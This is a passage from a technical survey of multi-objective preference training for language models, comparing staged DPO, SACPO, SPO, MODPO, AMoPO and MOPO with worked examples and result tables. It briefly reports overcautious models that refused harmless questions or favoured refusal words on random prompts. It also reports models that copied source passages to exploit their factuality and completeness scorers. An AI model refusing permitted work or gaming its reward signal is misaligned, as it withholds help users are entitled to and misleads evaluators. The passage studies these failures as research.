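In the example, 82% of the generator's answers are complete after the completeness round, but only 71% are after the citation round. This drop counts as forgetting by the usual definition, even though joint training would have produced the same model. So when an experiment finds a fall on the first criterion, that alone doesn't show that training in stages went wrong, because a model trained on two criteria will usually do worse on the first than a model trained on that one alone.

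Raising λ favours correct citation over completeness. With λ = 2, the second round uses a setting of 0.5, the citation multiplier is nine instead of three, and the probabilities become 0.137, 0.493 and 0.370. Correctly cited answers rise from 68% to 86%, while complete ones fall to 63%. Wachi and colleagues also extend the theorem to any number of criteria, each with its own λ and multiplier.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, proved order independence for a wider family of losses that includes DPO. They wanted to measure how much each source of preference data contributes to a model without training on every combination of sources. Under their assumptions, a round changes the relative log probability of two answers by the same amount whatever the reference model, so the changes from separate rounds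 add up. In the example, multiplying the completeness-only and citation-only probabilities, dividing by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the same 0.323, 0.387 and 0.290 without a second round.

### Where the assumptions fail

In the theorem, joint training means maximising the weighted sum of two rewards, which is different from pooling two sets of preference pairs. Suppose every pair of answers in the example appears equally often, and annotators label each pair once per criterion with the amount of noise that Bradley-Terry predicts. DPO on the pooled labels then fits roughly the average of the two preference probabilities, not the sum of the rewards. The resulting probabilities are about 0.421, 0.280 and 0.299, much nearer the reference model than the staged result is. Halving β gives 0.339, 0.375 and 0.286, which is close to the joint optimum but not equal to it. The theorem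 therefore doesn't imply that the mixed round in PA-RAG should have matched the staged ones.

Each round must also reach the exact minimum of its loss, and the DPO loss often has no minimum. Most datasets label each pair only once, and for such a pair the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. In practice the margin depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, neither of which appears in the theorem. IPO, a variant of DPO, penalises the squared distance from a fixed target margin, so its loss has a minimum at a finite margin. Tamine and colleagues explicitly assume a finite minimum, and they used IPO for their main experiments.

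Data coverage is a separate problem. Suppose the citation round compares only good answers with miscited ones. Its loss determines the ratio between those two answers' probabilities but does not constrain the thin answer's probability. If the thin answer stays at 0.176, the three probabilities are 0.374, 0.449 and 0.176, and the loss is as low as at the joint optimum, where the thin answer has 0.290. Pairs that differ only in a citation, like those in PA-RAG, leave much undetermined in the same way. That can be an advantage if the aim is to leave everything else unchanged, but then the theorem does not explain why training in stages works.

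The theorem also assumes that the model can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change made for one prompt affects others. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, found a clear example of this in models trained with SACPO's recipe. After the safety round, words that begin refusals became more likely even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. The exact solution would make refusals more likely only where they are safer than the alternatives. Tran and colleagues measured this bias at each position in the output and subtracted it during generation, which made the model more helpful at the same level of safety.

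Wachi and colleagues point out that the result depends on the form of the drift penalty. DPO uses the reverse KL divergence, whose solution multiplies probabilities by an exponential, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Other penalties don't have this property. For example, if a penalty led to probabilities being multiplied by $1 + r$, two rounds would give $(1+r)(1+g)$, while joint training would give $1 + r + g$. This assumption is the easiest to satisfy because standard DPO already meets it.

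Finally, the theorem uses the optimal λ, which depends on the true rewards. These are unknown, so λ has to be estimated. Wachi and colleagues bound how much worse the result can get when the estimates of the rewards and λ are imperfect, but the bound contains $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where Γ is the combined error. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000. The bound shows that perfect estimates would give a perfect result, but it is too large to tell us much about training with ordinary data.

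### SACPO's experiments

Wachi and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model with the starting model, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 risky prompts for harmlessness. The baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains separate reward and safety models, then applies reinforcement learning.

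| Training | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only (β = 0.1) | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only (β = 0.01) | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety at 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

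Lowering β/λ in the safety round mostly trades helpfulness for harmlessness, as the theorem predicts, but the last step made the model worse on both. Three of the four staged models beat Safe RLHF on both criteria, and each round took only about an hour on eight GPUs.

To test the order, Wachi and colleagues also trained for safety first, at 0.01, and then for helpfulness at the same four settings. They conclude that order basically makes no difference, with one notable exception. But under the theorem, a fair comparison keeps each criterion's setting the same in both orders, and only one pair of their models does this. Training for helpfulness at 0.1 and then safety at 0.01 gave 62.7% for helpfulness and 79.3% for safety, while the reverse order gave 67.2% and 80.7%. The helpfulness gap is about six prompts out of 129, so it could easily be chance, but the test is also too small to detect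 a moderate effect of order. The paper reports standard deviations of around one point, but these come from having GPT-4 judge the responses three times and leave out variation between training runs.

The exception is the model trained for safety and then for helpfulness, both at 0.01. It won only 42.8% of the helpfulness comparisons, so it was less helpful than the starting model even after helpfulness training. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the cause was optimisation error or the model's limited capacity. A setting of 0.01 also allows a lot of drift, and Tran and colleagues later found that a small β/λ combined with long training sometimes corrupted the model's text.

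In theory, each round could also use a different training method. Wachi and colleagues tried KTO, which doesn't need pairs because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, reaching 72.5% for helpfulness and 78.9% for harmlessness at its best-balanced setting. DPO followed by KTO for safety did badly, with harmlessness no higher than 53% at any setting, and they have no firm explanation for this.

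Training a new model for every λ is slow, so Wachi and colleagues proposed P-SACPO, which averages the parameters of the helpful model and a version of it that has had a deliberately strong round of safety training. With three quarters of the weight on the safer model, the merged model had win rates of 76.4% on helpfulness and 76.8% on harmlessness. That was almost 14 points higher on helpfulness than the safer model alone, and 2.5 points lower on harmlessness. Merging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety worked less well, and none of the three mixtures they tried exceeded 69% on harmlessness.

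There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Averaging the two models' log probabilities for whole answers, with weight $q$ on the safer model, would give exactly the joint optimum with $q\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. In the example, equal weights on the completeness-only model and the λ = 2 model give probabilities of 0.323, 0.387 and 0.290. P-SACPO averages parameters instead of log probabilities, so it has no such guarantee.

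### Later tests and corrections

Tamine and colleagues tested order independence more thoroughly. They divided UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, into nine sources and trained four small models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, on three, six or nine of these sources in three different orders. They measured how much the order changed the gap in log probability between the better and worse answer in 512 held-out pairs, and compared this with the change from retraining in the same order with a different random seed. Changing the order never had more than twice the effect of changing the seed. A smaller experiment with DPO instead of IPO had similar results.

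This gives the theorem some support, but the sources differed mainly in their prompts, and all the labels came from the same kind of overall score. Nothing in the design made the sources' preferences conflict, and order is much less likely to matter when the stages agree. Reversing two of PA-RAG's rounds slightly lowered its scores, and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* reports that a later stage's effect on earlier preferences depends partly on order.

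Tamine and colleagues also compared training in stages with pooled training for the smallest model. The two kinds of model differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the ordinary variation. They ranked 1% to 3% of the pairs differently, and this share grew with the number of sources. Again, there was little conflict between these sources.

The choice of λ has attracted the most direct criticism. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that SACPO needs the ideal λ in advance. Their method measures how unsafe the current model's answers are, raises λ if they are too unsafe, lowers it if they are safer than required, and trains again. For a fixed λ, their second-round loss is the same as SACPO's, because the original reference model appears twice in their formula and cancels. Their fixed-λ models still scored better than SACPO, perhaps because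 the second round starts from the original fine-tuned model rather than the helpful one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, these models did about as well as P-SACPO. Adjusting λ using a separate model that scores harm took under an hour more and clearly beat P-SACPO.

Du and colleagues also prove guarantees for their method, which depend on how well the preference data cover the possible answers. A second version of the method removes this dependence by collecting new pairs during training. However, its error bound includes the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers, so the guarantee is only of theoretical interest.

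*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that SACPO accumulated 20.4% more regret (shortfall from the best possible score) than the paper's own method over 1,172 prompts. The comparison favours the new method, because the score used its own model of harm and the same heavy penalty it had trained with. *BSO* (2026) objects that SACPO still needs several stages of training.

### Adding a term to protect the first criterion

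Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, take a more pessimistic view of plain staged training. They expect the second round to damage the first criterion, so their method, SPO, requires the second round to keep the first reward above a minimum. The first round is ordinary DPO. The solution for the second round is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r + g}{\beta}\right)$$

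where $\pi_1$ is the model after the first round and α sets the strength of the protection. DPO's usual trick turns this into a loss. Let $\Delta_1$ be the log ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, comparing $\pi_1$ with the original model $\pi_0$. Let $\Delta_2$ be the same difference comparing the model in training with $\pi_1$. "Chosen" refers to the second criterion in both. The loss is

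$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_2 - \alpha\beta\Delta_1\big)\big]$$

and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\alpha\beta\Delta_1 - \beta\Delta_2\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_2(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_2(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Since $\Delta_1$ depends only on two frozen models, it is a fixed number for each pair. It is positive when the first model also favours the chosen answer, which increases the pair's weight, and negative when the criteria conflict, which reduces it. With α and β both at 0.1, the values Lou and colleagues used, a $\Delta_1$ of 10 raises the initial weight only from 0.50 to 0.525 and −10 lowers it only to 0.475, but −100 lowers it to 0.27. Gaps that large are possible because log probabilities add up over every word of an answer.

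The trouble is that $\pi_1$ already contains the first reward. Substituting $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$ into the solution gives

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\, r + g}{\beta}\right)$$

so SPO counts the first criterion again. With α = 1, the completeness multiplier in the example becomes four instead of two:

| | Miscited | Good | Thin | Complete | Correctly cited |
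|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After completeness only | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.176 | 82% | 41% |
| Plain second round | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.290 | 71% | 68% |
| SPO, α = 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.395 | 0.276 | 72% | 67% |
| SPO, α = 1 | 0.377 | 0.453 | 0.170 | 83% | 62% |

At α = 1 the generator is as complete as it was before the citation round, but it scores about five points lower on correct citations. At α = 0.1 hardly anything changes.

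The repetition grows with more criteria. If every earlier criterion has the same α, each round adds α times each earlier reward, and these additions accumulate. After three rounds the total weights are $1+2\alpha$, $1+\alpha$ and 1, so α = 1 gives a ratio of 3:2:1. Older criteria gain this weight even though the loss for round $n$ subtracts the earlier log ratios with coefficients that shrink by a factor of $1-\alpha$ for each round further back. The order of the rounds therefore matters even with perfect training, and the first criterion always counts most.

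Extra weight on completeness is correct if the developer requires a minimum level of completeness and the citation round would otherwise take it below that level. α then works like λ, as a weight that enforces a constraint, and should be zero when completeness is already high enough. Lou and colleagues keep α fixed in their main experiments, although they also propose adjusting it to hold the earlier reward near a chosen level. If the developer has instead decided that the two criteria should count equally, the extra weight distorts the intended balance. SPO also repeats any mistakes in the first reward. If the completeness round taught the model to prefer long answers, the citation round would reinforce that preference.

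If training were exact, SPO would be unnecessary, because plain staged DPO would give the same model with β divided by $1+\alpha$ in the first round. SPO may still help in practice, because DPO tends to overshoot when each pair has only one label, and giving less weight to conflicting pairs could limit the damage.

### Does the protection work?

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, modified to make the conflict worse by adding refusals, which are harmless but useless. They trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second. GPT-4 scored the responses, seeing each pair in both orders. These are SPO's win rates against plain staged DPO:

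| Test set | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-helpful | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| HH-harmless | 41.9% | 57.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 40.5% | 54.3% |

At 7B, SPO was much more helpful and somewhat less harmless. Extra weight on helpfulness should have this effect, so the result doesn't show that SPO offers a better trade-off. Plain staged DPO with a larger β in the second round would also have kept more helpfulness and gained less harmlessness, as SACPO's experiments show. Lou and colleagues compared the methods only at β = 0.1.

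The 13B results are better evidence, since SPO won on both criteria. However, the harmlessness score also covered understanding of the request and quality of language. Lou and colleagues say that the plain staged model had overfitted and gave extremely simple harmless answers, which would lose points for quality. Part of SPO's lead on harmlessness may therefore come from better writing rather than safer answers.

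The plain staged 7B model overfitted severely. It refused 62.5% of 200 harmless questions after one epoch of harmlessness training (one pass through the data) and 46% after five, while the SPO model refused none at any point. This is the clearest evidence that SPO works as a safeguard, although the added refusals made the second round of training unusually destructive.

On the original dataset, Lou and colleagues reversed the order, putting harmlessness first. SPO then won about 76% of comparisons on harmlessness and 53% to 56% on helpfulness. If the term only shifted the balance between the criteria, we would expect SPO to lose on helpfulness, the second criterion, so the term probably also reduces overfitting.

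A more artificial experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Lou and colleagues created four criteria, each of which ranked answers higher if they contained a particular special token. An answer can contain all four tokens, so the criteria don't conflict, and with ideal training four plain rounds should teach the model to use all of them. The plain staged model used the first token in 10.7% of its answers, the second in 1.3%, the third in none and the last in 99.7%. SPO used the first in 98.0%, the second in 77.7%, the third in 64.7% and the last in 83.3%, and half of its answers contained all four.

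Plain staging may have failed because of poor coverage. Lou and colleagues added each of the other tokens to the training answers only 10% of the time, so most pairs in a later round carried no information about the earlier tokens. SPO's success is harder to explain, because its protective term should also be small on those pairs.

With four real criteria, SPO had a modest advantage over plain staged DPO. Lou and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, which rates each quality separately, in the order helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. SPO won 57.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity, which was trained last and so needed no protection from later rounds.

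## Training on all criteria at once, with weights or minimum levels

In staged training, the balance between criteria depends on how strong each round is. In joint training, the developer sets the balance explicitly, either by giving each criterion a weight or by choosing one to maximise and setting minimum levels for the others.

### Adding the scores or adding the losses

The simplest joint method is to take a weighted sum of each answer's scores and run ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. With equal weights, the miscited answer about American independence scores 0.5, the thin answer 0.75 and the good answer 1. Each pair then has a single label, even when the criteria disagree.

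Combining criteria with a weighted formula resembles asking people for an overall verdict, except that the formula applies the same weights every time. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Panacea* that two people can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better overall, because they weigh the criteria differently.

The drawback of using one label per pair is that it records which total is higher but not by how much. The thin answer beats the miscited one by 0.25 and the good answer beats it by 0.5, yet both comparisons produce the same kind of label. The developer could preserve these margins by drawing many labels per pair at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and DPO would then recover the best model for the weighted sum. The developer also has to relabel the data for every new set of weights.

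The other simple method keeps the labels separate and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains the pairs labelled for criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that criterion. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) describes a weighted sum like this as the most natural approach.

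When two criteria disagree about a pair of answers, let $w$ be the weight on the criterion that prefers the first answer. Training pushes the margin $m$ in proportion to $w - \sigma(m)$, so the push stops when $\sigma(m)$, the predicted chance of preferring the first answer, equals $w$. With $w = 0.7$, the margin settles at about 0.85. How strongly each criterion prefers its answer does not affect where the margin settles.

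Having many labels per pair only partly helps. Suppose the first answer has a reward lead of 3 on one criterion and trails by 1 on the other. With equal weights, its combined lead should be 1. Bradley-Terry predicts that people will prefer it 95% of the time on the first criterion and 27% of the time on the second. The weighted loss, like DPO on pooled labels, fits the average of these probabilities, 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, a lead of 10 on the first criterion would count for barely more than a lead of 3.

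### MODPO: subtracting the other rewards

Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective DPO (MODPO) to reach the best model for the weighted sum of rewards, without reinforcement learning. They start from the usual DPO relation, applied to the combined reward:

$$\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Next they choose one criterion $k$ that has preference pairs, and solve for its reward:

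$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) - \sum_{j\neq k} w_j r_j(x,y)\right)$$

The labels for criterion $k$ depend on differences in $r_k$, so $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the log ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Delta - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

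Training uses only the pairs for criterion $k$. The other criteria enter through the subtracted term, which reward models compute. SPO's protective term has the same form.

If the thin answer's citation reward is one unit higher than the miscited answer's and its completeness reward is one unit lower, then with labels for citations, β = 0.1 and equal weights, the expression inside σ is $0.2\Delta + 1$. This expression should equal the thin answer's one-unit lead on citations, so the best $\Delta$ is 0. The gain in citations and the loss of completeness cancel, and the model should leave the two answers' relative probability unchanged.

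The result changes if the thin answer is equally complete or more complete. In every row below, it leads by one unit on citations:

| Its lead in completeness reward | Expression inside σ | Best $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $0.2\Delta + 1$ | 0 |
| 0 | $0.2\Delta$ | 5 |
| +1 | $0.2\Delta - 1$ | 10 |

The pushes in the first row cancel only when averaged over many labels. At $\Delta = 0$, the 73% of labels that favour the thin answer each push towards it with a force of 0.27, and the other 27% each push back with a force of 0.73. If a dataset has only one label for the pair, nothing balances that label's push, so the model will still drift.

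The reward for another criterion can itself come from DPO. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first trained a harmless model with DPO and used its implicit reward in the subtracted term. With two criteria, the expression inside σ then compares the chosen and rejected answers on

$$\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{w_k}\;\pi_j(y|x)^{w_j}}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the model trained on the other criterion. This is a second round of DPO whose reference lies between the original model and $\pi_j$. MODPO used this way is really a form of staged training, with the weights built into the reference model.

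Some criteria have a scoring rule but no preference pairs. When this is true of every criterion, Zhou and colleagues label pairs at random and put every real reward in the subtracted term. Each response in a pair is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, so the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ is zero. $\Delta$ then equals the difference in combined reward divided by β, as it should.

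### How well MODPO works

In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with six settings of the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first relabelled the pairs with two public reward models and scored the results with the same models, so that the labels and the scores measured the same thing.

MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy way to be harmless, while MODPO generally did better on helpfulness. MODPO's advantage was larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, but at 0.5 it also moved a little further from the reference model. MODPO beat both the weighted DPO loss and averaging separately trained models at both values of β.

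Zhou and colleagues partly attribute MODPO's lead over the weighted loss to noise, because MODPO learns one criterion at a time while the weighted loss learns two at once from separate noisy datasets. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The weighted loss also has a different optimum, which largely ignores the strength of each preference, and this could explain the gap just as well. Collecting many labels for each pair would remove most of the noise and show whether the gap remained.

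In a second experiment with the original human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness. MODPO again had the better front. Swapping the criterion that supplied the pairs with the one that supplied the reward made little difference, as the theory predicts.

The long-form experiments are closer to question answering from retrieved documents, because they use QA-Feedback, a dataset in which a model answers questions from Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information, and compared whole answers. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on these comparisons combined with a reward for relevance, factuality or completeness.

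MODPO beat reinforcement learning in all three combinations at similar levels of drift, most clearly for relevance and factuality. The reward models for those two give each part of a sentence either +1 or −1, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this makes reinforcement learning noisier. The same reward models supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the measured improvement could come from exploiting their mistakes.

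When factuality or completeness had a high weight, some models sometimes copied passages straight from the source. Copying avoids both invented facts and missing information, so it raises both scores without necessarily giving the reader a better answer. Adjusting the balance between the two criteria would therefore not have removed this shortcut. Zhou and colleagues first tried relevance, factuality and completeness together, then replaced completeness with the overall preference because copying satisfied two of the three. MODPO beat reinforcement learning with either set of criteria.

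The clearest advantage is cost. These are the GPU hours needed to train one language model:

| Task | MODPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form answers | 9.4 | 34.0 |

The reward models need training only once, but each new set of weights requires training a new language model. Six safety models would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning.

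### AMoPO: no reward models

MODPO normally needs a reward model for every criterion but one. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) removed the reward models in *AMoPO*, along with the reference model. They add the name of a criterion and the answer's score on it to the prompt, which gives a slightly different prompt $x_k$ for each criterion. In place of DPO's implicit reward, AMoPO uses β times the answer's average log probability per token:

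$$s_k(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x_k)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. With $\alpha_k$ as the weight on criterion $k$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k \log\sigma\big(s_k(y_w) - s_k(y_l)\big)\Big]$$ Each term is essentially the SimPO loss for one criterion.

The weights change during training and depend on the model's confidence. For each criterion, the method calculates the mean and variance of the model's token probabilities and draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts these numbers into weights that sum to one. Means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 before the random variation. The weights therefore tend to vary around equal values, with a slight preference for criteria on which the model is already confident, and a user has no obvious reason to want that balance.

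Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. These are the win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| SPO | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| MODPO | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 63.9% |

For the 7B model, SimPO gets most of AMoPO's improvement over DPO using a single criterion, so the form of the loss probably matters more than the extra criteria. The 14B result is better evidence for AMoPO itself.

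Changing the weights helped little in the smaller models. With equal fixed weights, the 7B model scored 57.6% and the 14B model scored 63.6%, both within a point of their scores with the full method. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, the 7B model did slightly better with fixed weights. Changing the weights helped more in a 32B model, raising its AlpacaEval score from 65.3% to 69.3%.

These results don't show how AMoPO handles conflicting criteria. The three criteria improved together during training, and Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness rarely disagree in the original HelpSteer. The loss, as written, also uses the same chosen answer for every criterion, so it can't represent a pair like the thin and miscited answers, where the better answer depends on the criterion.

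### MOPO: minimum levels instead of weights

Weights are hard to interpret. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would actually imply. Their method, MOPO, published at ICML 2026, maximises one primary criterion while keeping the others above minimum levels, or floors:

$$\max_\pi\; P(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_k(\pi) \geq b_k \text{ for each secondary criterion } k$$

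$P$ is the chance that the model's answer beats one from a comparison model on the primary criterion. $Q_k$ is the same chance for a secondary criterion, $b_k$ is its floor, and τ plays the role that β has in DPO. The solution has a familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the chances that answer $y$ wins. As in SACPO, each minimum level becomes a weight $\lambda_k$. Training raises or lowers this weight as needed, as in Du and colleagues' method.

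Suppose completeness is the primary criterion and citations have a minimum level. The miscited answer wins 60% of comparisons on completeness and 30% on citations, while the thin answer wins 40% and 70%. With τ = 0.08, the value Agnihotri and colleagues used, and a citation weight of λ = 0, training multiplies the miscited answer's probability by about 12 relative to the thin one's. At λ = 0.5 it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and at λ = 1 it multiplies the thin answer's probability by about 12 relative to the miscited one's. Training raises λ only as far as needed to meet the minimum for citations.

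Each training step has four parts:

1. Estimate the secondary criteria pessimistically, by giving more weight to the examples on which the model looks worst. Limited data could otherwise make a model seem to meet a floor that it misses.
2. Adjust each $\lambda_k$ according to that estimate.
3. Use the formula above to calculate how much more or less likely each answer in the data should become.
4. Train the model to imitate the answers in proportion to those multipliers.

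The last part is weighted imitation, so MOPO learns from preference pairs without using the DPO loss.

Every 500 steps, MOPO replaces the reference with a recent version of the model and resets the minimum levels for the secondary criteria to 99.95% of what that version reached. The 20 resets over 10,000 steps together allow a secondary criterion to fall by about 1%. This mainly prevents the model from getting worse and does not by itself enforce a user's chosen standard, although Agnihotri and colleagues also varied the minimum levels to trace a Pareto front. They prove a condition under which a minimum level guarantees a Pareto-optimal result, but consider it too conservative and computationally demanding to use in practice.

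In experiments with five models, MOPO usually beat the alternatives on two criteria at once. With three criteria, these were the normalised rewards for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the criteria agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
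| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM steers the model during generation, using a reward model that takes the user's weights as input. MOPO produces more helpful and humorous responses, but PARM's are more harmless. On phi-1.5, a much smaller model, PARM beat MOPO on all three criteria, but a variant of MOPO with a smooth penalty for approaching the minimum level did better than both.

There is some reason to doubt MODPO's poor scores, because Agnihotri and colleagues list a reinforcement-learning step among their settings for MODPO, and the original method has no such step. The outputs were also limited to 64 tokens for the assistant task and 32 for summaries, so the results are weak evidence about long, cited answers.

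Agnihotri and colleagues tested minimum levels more directly by setting a lower and an upper limit on response length. The mean length was within the range in every case, but individual responses can still fall outside it because the method constrains averages. Likewise, a minimum level for citation quality could allow some badly cited answers if others were good enough to compensate.

### Choosing between a floor and a weight

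A minimum level works well when the user knows what is good enough. If a publisher requires 90% citation precision and gains little from 97%, it makes sense to set the minimum at 90% and otherwise train for completeness. Weights are better when every improvement matters and the user can say how much of one criterion to give up for another.

The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each reward. If the completeness reward is doubled, equal weights have the same effect as a two-to-one ratio in favour of completeness. A minimum level for citations doesn't have this problem. But MOPO's minimum levels are probabilities of beating a comparison model, so the publisher would still have to work out which level corresponds to 90% precision.

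A floor can also be impossible to meet, or so demanding that the model does much worse on the primary criterion. The right λ is also hard to find. Agnihotri's thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that methods which adjust λ during training often satisfy constraints only weakly or swing back and forth. MOPO's pessimistic estimates should reduce the risk of missing a floor, but they do not guarantee that a trained language model will meet it on new prompts.

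### Can weights reach the whole front?

A common objection to weights is that no choice of weights can produce some good compromises. Agnihotri and colleagues use two toy problems to make this objection and argue for minimum levels. In both problems, the answer to a prompt $x$ is a number $y$ between 0 and 1.

In the first example, the rewards are $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$. The best compromises run from $y = 0$ to $y = 0.25$, and changing the weight moves the best answer smoothly across that whole range. A model trained with one set of weights covers only one part of the Pareto front, but that is not a reason to avoid training more models with different weights.

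The second is a better example. Its rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. Raising $y$ always improves the first reward and worsens the second, so no single answer dominates another. Yet both rewards curve upwards as functions of $y$, so their weighted sum is always highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. No weights select an answer in between, whereas a floor on the second reward can. For the prompt $x = 0$:

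| Answer | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $y = 0.5$ | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| $y = 1$ | 1 | −0.69 |
| $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, by coin toss | 0.50 | −0.35 |

In reply to the objection, the last row shows that choosing between the two extreme answers by coin toss gives a higher average reward on both criteria than always giving the middle answer. Language models already choose their answers at random, so they could in principle mix the two extremes this way.

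If one model answers a fraction $t$ of requests and any other model answers the rest, the average score on each criterion is $t$ times the first model's score plus $1-t$ times the second's. Every point on the straight line between two achievable results is therefore also achievable, so the set of achievable averages is convex and the front never curves inward. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses this property to show that, when policies can be random, linear weights find all the weakly Pareto-optimal ones (those that no other policy beats on every criterion).

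Zhong and colleagues prove a similar result for language models, assuming that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and that training reaches the best result for every set of weights. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems too optimistic because their own method trains only a small set of added parameters. However, their experiments did produce convex fronts.

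MOPO's derivation also supports the reply. With one floor, its optimum maximises $P + \lambda Q - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which sum to one, and a smaller drift penalty. With exact training, then, any result that a floor can reach can also be reached with some combination of weights and penalty. Agnihotri and colleagues' proof that certain methods miss the front concerns averaging the parameters of separately trained models. They list MODPO among those methods, although it trains directly on the weighted sum.

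The objection is much stronger when mixing is impossible or unacceptable. *Harmony Harness* (2026) raises it for choosing among a finite set of agent harnesses (the software that connects a language model to its tools), where a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. It proposes Tchebycheff scoring instead, which measures how far each option falls short of an ideal result on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the second toy problem, with an ideal of (1, 0) and equal weights, this selects $y \approx 0.69$, which no weighted sum would select.

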